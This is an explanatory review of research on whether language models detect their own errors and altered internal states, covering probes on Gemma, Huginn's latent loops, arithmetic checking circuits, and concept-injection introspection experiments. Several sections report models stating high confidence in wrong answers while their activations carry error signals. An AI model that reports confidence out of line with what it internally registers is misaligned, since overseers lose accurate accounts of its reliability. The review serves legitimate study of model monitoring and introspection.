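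The paper gives two figures for Gemma's probe. The 0.958 comes from the main comparison of predictors, which used cross-validated scores from layer 30 on 1,764 wrong answers. The 0.892 appears with a plot of the distribution of the layer-30 probe's scores for caught and missed errors. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are well above the 0.74 for stated confidence.

The probe read activations from a point in the prompt before the request to verify the answer. Its score also had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma then favoured "Y" over "N", so much of the verdict was already present before the request.

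When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it almost always changed it. But only about a third of its changes to wrong answers produced the right one, whether or not it had caught the error. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed, and the probe predicted this only weakly (AUROC 0.61 on 856 changed answers). The researchers interpret the probe's result as a sign that the model has some information about whether it can fix an error, but a signal this weak would often be wrong about individual answers.

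They also tested whether the line break affects the verdict. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. When they left the answer intact and removed the information at the line break instead, nothing changed. Removing it at both the line break and the last token of the answer did more damage in some layers than removing it at the answer alone. The line break therefore holds enough information for a verdict, but the model has another copy and can produce a verdict without it.

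### Why the researchers call this second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues apply Fleming and Daw's second-order model. They treat output probability as the signal that produces the answer, and the line-break activations as the partly separate evaluation. They compare the two to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone might recall the wrong name for an actor, then hear themselves say it and recognise that it belongs to someone else.

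They argue that a first-order system could not detect its own errors, because it has already chosen the answer it rates most highly. But a trivia question has many possible answers, so a first-order system could give its best answer only a 30% chance of being right and sensibly reply "N" without preferring any other answer.

The stronger evidence is that output probability didn't predict which errors Gemma would catch, while stated confidence and the line-break activations did. But output probability here means the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, an imperfect summary of the first-order signal because it can be low simply when an answer has several possible spellings or wordings. The results rule out the verdict being a simple readout of this average, but a better summary of the model's probabilities over different answers might predict the verdict better.

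### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

The probe learned to predict what Gemma would say about its answers, and what Gemma says is often wrong. The probe's AUROC of 0.958 therefore doesn't measure how well Gemma detects errors. Suppose a model makes ten errors and catches three. A probe that ranks those three above the other seven has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the model missed seven errors.

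Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.46 with whether the answer was right, about half its correlation with the strength of the verdict. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as output probability's 0.76. The separate evaluation explains Gemma's verdicts much better than output probability does, but the confidence it produces is no more accurate.

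*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small set of components pushes a model's stated confidence too high for whatever answer it has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. The paper notes that these components are only part of the system for estimating confidence. A confidence rating could therefore combine a useful evaluation from elsewhere in the model with an upward push that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

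In smaller models, a tendency to state high confidence may hide most of the evaluation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether they were right or wrong. A probe might still find useful information inside these models that their ratings don't show.

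### A second look at the question

Gemma checked the answer in a new prompt containing only the question, the answer and the instructions. Its verdict could therefore depend only on that text and on what it had learned in training. If one run reached an answer soundly and another reached the same answer through errors that canceled out, Gemma would see the same prompt and give the same verdict for both. The experiment therefore can't show that Gemma kept a record of how it computed the original answer.

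Kumaran and colleagues note that showing a model its earlier answer recreates the activations it had when it first wrote that answer. This is true if all the preceding text is the same. In their experiments, the original prompt began with the instructions about confidence, but the later one put them after the answer, so the model may repeat much of its earlier processing but doesn't repeat it exactly. Ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.63.

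The ratings Gemma gave immediately after its original answers are better evidence on this point, because they could depend on the activations that produced those answers. But output probability explained only about 5% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 8% in the later ones, so there is no sign that the original ratings depended more on how the model produced the answer.

Gemma could also check answers it hadn't written. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write one plausible wrong answer, one clearly wrong answer and one unrelated to the topic. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same questions. The comparison with its own errors isn't entirely fair, because those come from questions Gemma couldn't answer, while it knew the right answer to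 most of the full set. Still, Gemma can evidently reject another model's wrong answer without access to how that answer was produced.

Some of the verdict may also come from the question alone. Removing the information about the answer reduced Qwen's sensitivity to errors (d′) from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of it remained. The researchers attribute this to information in the question about its difficulty. Gemma lost nearly all its sensitivity in the same test, which suggests that its verdicts depend much more than Qwen's on the particular answer.

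To control for difficulty, the researchers had Gemma answer each question 20 times with some randomness and recorded how often it was right. A probe for this success rate and a probe for the verdict used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, which the researchers take as evidence that the verdict doesn't merely reflect difficulty. But two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activation space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their other result is more convincing. Adding the line-break signal to the success rate and other measures improved the prediction of whether Gemma would change its answer, raising the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958.

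Comparing Gemma with another model would help here, as it did for shared difficulty. If Gemma caught errors in its own answers that a model of similar ability missed, that would be some evidence that Gemma has information specific to itself.

### From recalling facts to calculating

The researchers chose factual questions because these leave no written reasoning for the model to revisit. A wrong fact can look wrong once it is written, since the model may associate the answer with another question. A wrong calculation offers fewer such clues. When a model answers "43" to 6 × 7 − 5, nothing about the number itself is suspicious. The model has to redo at least part of the calculation, and if it gets 48 for the product again, 43 will seem correct.

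The error-detection experiment also covered one other task, in which Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The analysis included only the 3,395 "neutral" cases, because Gemma almost never rejected its answers to the rest. Gemma confirmed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, so it told them apart much less well than on trivia. The line-break probe still predicted which errors Gemma would catch, with an AUROC of 0.81. The signal therefore isn't limited to trivia, but this task, like trivia, requires a single judgement rather than a chain of dependent steps.

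Only the work on how models produce ratings includes mathematics. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the patching and swapping experiments on mathematics problems, 40% of which Gemma solved, and the line break again influenced its stated confidence. This helps locate the source of the rating, but they didn't test whether the rating falls when an intermediate step goes wrong.

Research on smaller models suggests that models may have difficulty checking their own arithmetic. Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into arithmetic solutions and traced how models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detected them. The models relied mainly on attention components that compare the written digits, and these components operate in earlier layers than the ones that finish the calculation. A check that runs this early can't compare the written answer with the correct result, because the model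 hasn't computed that result yet.

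## Do a model's activations register errors that it does not report?

A model might state high confidence in a wrong answer while its activations contain signs of the error. To test for this, researchers compare a probe's prediction of whether an answer is right with the model's own statements about it. Some of this research uses models designed to do more of their reasoning silently.

### Models that reason in hidden states

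In an ordinary language model, activations pass through each layer once per token. Huginn-3.5B, an experimental open model, passes them through the same block of layers repeatedly, 32 times by default, before producing each token. This lets it do more computation on a question without writing more text (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*). Extra loops improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes by a lot.

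Two other models, Coconut and CODI, reason silently between the question and the answer by feeding the last layer's activations back in as the next input, without converting them into a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small versions of these models need the fed-back activations. Removing them lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI, but made almost no difference on puzzles that involve following a chain of links.

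Huginn's loop starts from random noise, so the same question can lead to different silent computations and different answers. Researchers can therefore compare a good computation with a bad one on exactly the same question, which they can't do with an ordinary model.

Du, Dong and Ning (2025) did this on a large scale in *Latent Thinking Optimization*. For individual computations, they also converted the hidden state at various points in the loop into the tokens it favoured. The table shows the top three tokens for two sums, with the loop extended to 64 passes.

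| Passes through the loop | (3 × 2) + 1, correct answer 7 | (8 − 2) + 2, correct answer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | -, 1, 3 | -, 1, 2 |
| 32 | 6, 1, 5 | 6, 4, 1 |
| 48 | 6, 1, 7 | 6, 4, - |
| 64 | 7, 1, 6 | 6, 4, 8 |

In both sums, 6 is the correct intermediate result. Huginn goes on to 7 in the first sum but stays at 6 in the second. The second computation therefore seems to fail at the last step, like DeepSeek V3 when it recalled two facts but didn't add them. Nothing in the decoded tokens shows that this 6 is only an intermediate result.

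These are selected examples. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), by other researchers, applied the logit lens and a similar method to Huginn's arithmetic and found little evidence of a structured sequence of hidden steps in the model's loop, although it didn't rule one out.

### Predicting Huginn's errors

Du and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's hidden thoughts whether its answer was correct. They defined a good thought as one that led to a right answer, so the classifier measures correctness rather than fidelity. They had Huginn answer each test question 20 times and used the classifier's scores to choose one answer. For comparison, they also chose answers using Huginn's own verbal evaluations.

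| Questions | Classifier's AUROC | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy, chosen by classifier | Accuracy, chosen by Huginn's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.987 | 51.7% | 53.8% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 0.884 | 32.6% | 38.5% | 26.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.671 | 50.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.807 | 27.8% | 29.9% | 22.6% |

The classifier's choices improved accuracy on all four sets, while Huginn's own evaluations clearly lowered it on two. The hidden thoughts therefore contain information about correctness that Huginn's evaluations leave out.

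The AUROC of 0.987 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier could score that high without any information about how a particular computation went. Of the 1,000 SVAMP test problems, Huginn got 486 right on every attempt, 454 wrong on every attempt, and 60 right on some attempts and wrong on others. If half the attempts at those 60 problems were right, a classifier that could only tell which of the three groups a problem belonged to would have an AUROC of about 0.998.

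The small gain in accuracy is better evidence, because choosing between attempts at the same problem can only help on the 60 mixed problems. An accuracy of 53.8% means 538 correct answers, and 486 of those were on problems that Huginn always got right. That leaves about 52 correct out of the 60 mixed problems, compared with about 31 for a single attempt. Problem difficulty can't explain the difference, because it is the same for every attempt at a problem.

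But the classifier may have done some of the checking itself. It has two transformer layers as wide as Huginn's, was trained on about 177,000 attempts at SVAMP problems, and read the hidden states at every token of the output, including the answer. A classifier this powerful might learn to recognise that an answer doesn't fit a question. Ruling this out would require a comparison with an equally powerful classifier that saw only the question and answer, and the study's baselines did not include one.

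Some of the reasoning may not have been silent either. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports that Huginn does much better on GSM8K when it writes out its steps, scoring 24.87% and 38.13%. Huginn's 32.6% in Du and colleagues' test is between these scores, so its answers there probably included written steps. SVAMP is closer to a silent test, since the first ten output tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.980 on SVAMP but only 0.742 on GSM8K.

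### Computing a sum without using it to check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined how four small, ordinary models check arithmetic. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a written solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model checked the solution silently, then said in one word whether it was valid.

The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence, or in both. The models did fairly well when only the equation was wrong, but much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

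| Model | Error only in the equation | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct version of it. Guessing would earn 25%. On the repeated error, two of these models scored lower than that because they nearly always answered "valid". Yet when the prompt stopped at the equals sign, every model completed the sum correctly every time.

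To find out why, the researchers looked for the connections inside each network that determined its verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of them were enough to reproduce it. These included the digit-comparing attention components mentioned earlier, which the researchers call consistency heads. The heads sit in the lower and middle layers. When the equation contains 16 and the sentence 13, the second digits don't match and the model answers "invalid", but when both contain 16, the digits match.

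An intervention confirmed that these components matter. The researchers gave the models solutions with the same error in both places, but replaced the activity of a few consistency heads with those heads' activity on a solution whose numbers disagreed. The models then rejected many of the faulty solutions. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement in randomly chosen attention heads.

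Probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations could decode the correct result only in the higher layers, after this check. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which probes could decode much of the result in the middle layers. It was also the best at detecting repeated errors, which fits the explanation, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

The later words of the prompt don't solve the problem, because information moves only upwards through the layers in a single pass. Attention in layer 12 can use what earlier tokens produced by that depth, but not what they produce in layer 22. The correct sum can reach the check only if something carries it back down to a lower layer.

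The researchers created such a route in Qwen2.5-1.5B by copying activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result, where the model has computed what the next digit should be, and adding them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on solutions where only the equation was wrong. Similar changes greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini.

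Before this change, the activations contained both the 16 written in the prompt and, in the higher layers, the correct 13. No part of the network compared the two, but a researcher with a probe could have done so and caught the error.

The tests covered only sums of two single-digit numbers in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Larger models may compute such sums earlier or check them differently. The errors were also planted in the text, so the results don't show what happens when a model makes a mistake in its own silent computation.

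### Signs of error in written reasoning

Written reasoning gives only indirect evidence about silent computation, because both the model and a probe can reread the earlier steps. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had nine models solve competition mathematics problems step by step. For each model, they trained a probe on that model's solutions to 100 problems to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer.

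On 200 new problems that Qwen2.5-3B attempted, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, that confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but still express confidence in their wrong solutions.

They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the first written step, which scored only 0.59. The probe's score of 0.95 came from activations at the end of the whole solution, so the comparable figure is its score on the first step alone, 0.787. That is still about 0.20 higher, but the text classifier used only which words and numbers appeared and couldn't do any mathematics.

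In one of their examples, a farmer's 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks for the total in a week. The model correctly found 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and stated full confidence. The probe gave the solution a high error score. A person reading the solution would see the mistake immediately, though the classifier might miss it.

To control for difficulty, the researchers had several models solve 50 problems five times each and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B. For a model trained to reason at length, right solutions had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, though that could be chance.

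Another possible problem is that the researchers cut solutions off at 512 tokens. An unfinished solution would presumably count as wrong, and a probe on its last token could easily detect that it was cut off. This might help explain why Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of its training problems, compared with 53% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but had the highest probe score, 0.977.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct errors, in four ways.

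- They removed the pattern that the probe associated with errors from the activations as the model wrote. Depending on the strength and the model, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- They used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem. Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems.
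- They asked the model to revise its solutions, which lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point.
- They inserted activations from a right solution while the model wrote a new one. An equal blend of the two reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects errors but plays no part in causing or preventing them. The last test supports this only weakly, because activations from a different text can disrupt a model's writing whatever role the error signal plays. Subtracting the error pattern in the same experiment even raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on a small set of problems.

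The second test is better evidence about the probe than about the model. If the probe could tell right solutions from wrong ones as well as its score of 0.95 suggests, it should have been good at choosing between solutions to the same problem. It did only slightly better than chance with Qwen2.5-3B and slightly worse than chance with Qwen2.5-7B. Much of its high score probably came from recognising which problems the model would fail.

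### Errors planted in earlier steps

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, distinguished an error in the reasoning from a wrong final answer. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and used them to make 1,400 conversations in which the earlier steps appeared as the model's own replies. In 900 of these, they replaced one reply with a wrong one, for example by using 3 + 3 where the problem required 3 × 3. Nothing in the conversation pointed out the error.

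Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, distinguished the corrupted conversations from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested. The same probes couldn't predict which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

The models showed almost no sign of doubt, and the four that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, models gave ratings at one extreme or the other, and their lowest-rated answers were wrong about as often as their highest-rated ones.

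The researchers took more care than most to rule out simpler explanations. They paired each corrupted conversation with a clean one on the same problem, so problem difficulty couldn't explain the result. Keeping whole problems out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When they trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth, the AUROC was above 0.91 whichever type they left out.

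However, the probe seems to have needed little of the models' computation, because most of the signal was already available in the tokens of the conversation. Before the first layer, a token's activations encode only the token itself, yet a probe given the average of these activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of about 0.91. Probes on the final token did no better than chance before the first layer, but their AUROC rose by about 0.4 after it. Goel and colleagues take this jump as evidence that the signal comes from computation, but a single layer of attention could produce it by gathering information about the earlier tokens.

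The researchers also tested three ways to act on the probe's warnings. The table shows the results for 65 corrupted conversations with Qwen2.5-3B. "Rescued" means a wrong final answer became right, and "broken" means the reverse.

| Response to a warning | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

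Redoing the previous step worked well for errors in units, rescuing seven answers and breaking one, but it broke more answers than it rescued when the model had used the wrong percentage. Sampling several next steps was safer but rarely changed the answer; with Llama-3.1-8B, it rescued four answers and broke none. These numbers are too small to show that any of the methods is reliable.

The probe gave warnings in nearly all conversations before the model redid a step and in 32 to 39% afterward, but accuracy did not rise by a matching amount. The models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems without planted errors, so many of their wrong answers had other causes.

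### Do error signals belong to the model that made the error?

If a model's activations contained information about its errors that other models' activations lack, a probe on another model should predict those errors less well than a probe on the model itself. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) provides a test of this with Gnosis, a small network with about 5 million parameters that reads a model's last-layer activations and attention patterns. In most of the paper's tests, the model wrote out its reasoning.

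Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on a broad set of academic questions. It could predict failure nearly as accurately from the first 40% of a solution as from the whole solution.

Most of the information that Gnosis uses is also available to other models, although the researchers describe it as a self-awareness mechanism. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged the mathematics of a larger model in the same family with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Gnosis scored 0.85, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 by reading only the text. These results agree with Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own activations gave no advantage in predicting its success at mathematics.

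### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

A probe is trained on labels that the model never had, which mark each answer as right or wrong, so it may detect errors that the model itself does not. Suppose a model has computed 6 × 7 as 48, and its activations represent 6, 7 and 48 but not the fact that this is an error. A powerful enough probe, trained on thousands of labelled examples, could learn that 48 doesn't go with 6 and 7, a connection that the model had not made. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can compute so little themselves, but they can still pick up how hard the question is or which words it contains.

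A model may also not use a pattern that a probe can read, as Merin found. Aswal and colleagues compared CODI with a control model that had learned filler tokens in place of hidden thoughts. Using the logit lens, they found correct intermediate results more often at the filler tokens than in CODI's thoughts. But the control model depended less on its filler than CODI did on its thoughts. Removing the filler lowered the control model's arithmetic accuracy by only 5 percentage points, while removing CODI's thoughts lowered its accuracy by 16.

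The studies differ in which of these explanations they test.

| Study | How silent was the computation? | Control for difficulty | Comparison with visible text | Test of whether the model uses the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Mostly silent on SVAMP, probably partly written on GSM8K | Choosing among answers to the same question | None with a text-only classifier | None |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Silent check of a written solution | Right and wrong versions of the same problem | Not needed, since the error is in the text | Yes, interventions changed the verdict |
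| Yuan and colleagues | Written | 13 to 24 problems per model with both outcomes | A simple word-based classifier on the first step | Steering and inserted activations, with little benefit |
| Goel and colleagues | Written earlier steps with planted errors | Clean and corrupted versions of the same problem | Averaged input tokens, which already gave about 0.91 | Indirect, by redoing the faulty step |
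| Ghasemabadi and Niu | Mostly written | None in the main tests | Other models that judged the text | None |

Du and colleagues have the best evidence that activations carry information about how a particular attempt went, because they kept the question the same across attempts. Bertolazzi and colleagues have the best evidence about what a model uses to check an answer, which in their study was whether the written digits matched. Neither study shows that a model represents a mistake in its own silent computation as an error.

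To show that a model uses an internal signal of error when it states its confidence, researchers would need to find a signal that differs between good and bad attempts at the same question, then show that changing it changes the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed the second part for a signal stored after an answer, but they didn't test that signal on slips within a multi-step calculation.

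A probe that reliably flags errors is useful whether or not the model "knows" about them, so someone who can inspect the activations may not need to settle whether it does. The question matters more to someone who can only ask the model.

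## Can a model tell when its internal states have been altered?

Researchers who alter a model's activations can check the model's report against a known change, which they can rarely do when the model makes a mistake on its own.

Researchers run sham trials, in which they change nothing, to measure how often the model reports a change anyway. Nearly all the models in these experiments answered without a chain of thought, so any detection by those models had to come from silent computation.

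### Concept injection

The best-known method, called concept injection, comes from Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted "thoughts" in Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a pattern, v, that represents dust.
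2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher may inject thoughts into the model's network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model reads the question and replies, add the pattern to its activations at one layer. If the original activations are h, the altered ones are h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. Compare the replies with those from sham trials.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model could have detected the injection from its own text rather than from its silent computation. An injected pattern makes a model more likely to write the concept's word, and the model can then notice that the word is odd. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, compared its mental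 state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

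Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. To check whether injections make a model answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the same injections didn't increase "yes" answers. A model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the concept, so Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be much larger than concept patterns to have any effect, and even then the model detected them on only 9 of 100 trials.

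The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injected concept. This test resembles a situation where someone hopes a model will mention a problem without being told what to look for.

### Disowning an answer

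Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error detection because it concerns something the model appears to have written. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept it as intentional. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

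The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This is a form of privileged access, and it could help a model detect when it has computed one answer but written another, such as 73 instead of 37.

Comparing a model's answer with its earlier activations would not catch most miscalculations. If a model miscalculates 6 × 7 and answers "43", that answer is what its activations led to, so the two would agree.

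### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated concept injection on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4 to 54% of trials, and Llama on 4 to 32%. The models named the right concept much less often, on at most 14% of trials for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was tested on only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

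When the models guessed wrong, they tended to give common, pleasant words for concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with a vague sense of the injected concept would make near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

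Two further experiments support this separation. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This hint raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, and Qwen named the concept far less often. Much of its apparent success at naming concepts therefore came from the injection pushing it towards the right word as it wrote.

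Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people invent plausible explanations for their own mental processes. The models seem to detect that something is odd but confabulate the details.

Qwen's reports of injections are hard to separate from a tendency to say "yes". At many layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. On 29% of trials at one of the more promising layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands, and on 16% it answered "yes" to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so the researchers think part of the effect is real.

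Other attempts on open models have been less successful. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies and, for Llama, kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25% in some layer, so their rates describe favourable settings. *Introspection or entropy?* also re-examined concept injection in open models. One explanation proposed for these results is that an injection changes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, which can make an unlikely "yes" more likely without any introspection.

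### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

A signal may also be present earlier in the network but missing from the model's final answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept only while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange. They then removed the injection, asked the model about it, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token. The model could detect the injection only through information stored in its activations from the opening exchange.

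With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the network. The difference between injection and sham trials appeared at about layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%. The signal then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

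The logit lens result is better evidence than a probe's success would be, because the lens uses the model's own conversion from activations to words. Its readings shifted towards "yes" before the last layers shifted them back towards "no". Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in their two larger models on trials where the models denied an injection.

One possible reason is that training discourages assistants from claiming inner states. For some older Claude models, Lindsey found that variants trained to avoid refusals detected injections better than the standard versions, although some of these variants also gave many false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise concludes that models can detect injections better than they do by default.

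Injections hardly affected Qwen's answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injections. Part of the rise in "yes" answers to that question may therefore come from a general loss of certainty.

The other result comes from asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" on 99.9% of trials and "death" on 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that random noise could not produce this. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept also makes its name more likely as an answer, so the model could choose it from a list without recognising that anyone injected it.

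Prompt wording had a large and unpredictable effect. Across 24 prompts, accuracy on injection and sham trials ranged from about 50% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt was a vague question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, along with a block of meaningless filler text. The informative document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A model's denial under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal of the injection, and success may not carry over to other prompts.

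### Labels that the input gives away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel examined whether experiments like these show introspection at all, using their conditions of privileged access and second-order computation, described earlier. They found that two earlier studies failed the privileged access condition.

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model short sentences about everyday behaviour. For each sentence, they measured how strongly the model's activations matched a chosen pattern and labelled the result high or low. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the labels of new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

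But the pattern came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical behaviour, so a model could predict the label by judging the behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The new pattern still measured something in the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

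Ji-An and colleagues had also used patterns they found without ethical labels, by looking for the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input tokens alone, before any layer had processed them, and it predicted the labels for these patterns at least as well as the model did.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between what a model remembers and what it reads, such as when it remembers that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the group from just two names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was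 right 57% of the time for the remembered answer, compared with 48% for the model itself. The classifier may have relied on how common the names are, since models tend to remember facts about common names more reliably.

These results show that the original successes have a simpler explanation. The same problem affects confidence when a model can judge difficulty from the question. The results don't prove that the models lack access to their activations, because a model might be able to sense meaningful patterns but not the arbitrary ones that shuffled labels produce.

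### Is the state altered or just unusual?

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects, because in Lindsey's experiment the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations.

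| Type of trial | Is the model's state unusual? | Did anyone alter its activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | no | no |
| Concept injection | yes | yes |
| Prompt about an obsession | yes | no |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing". But they often answered "injection" when the obsession came from the prompt. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

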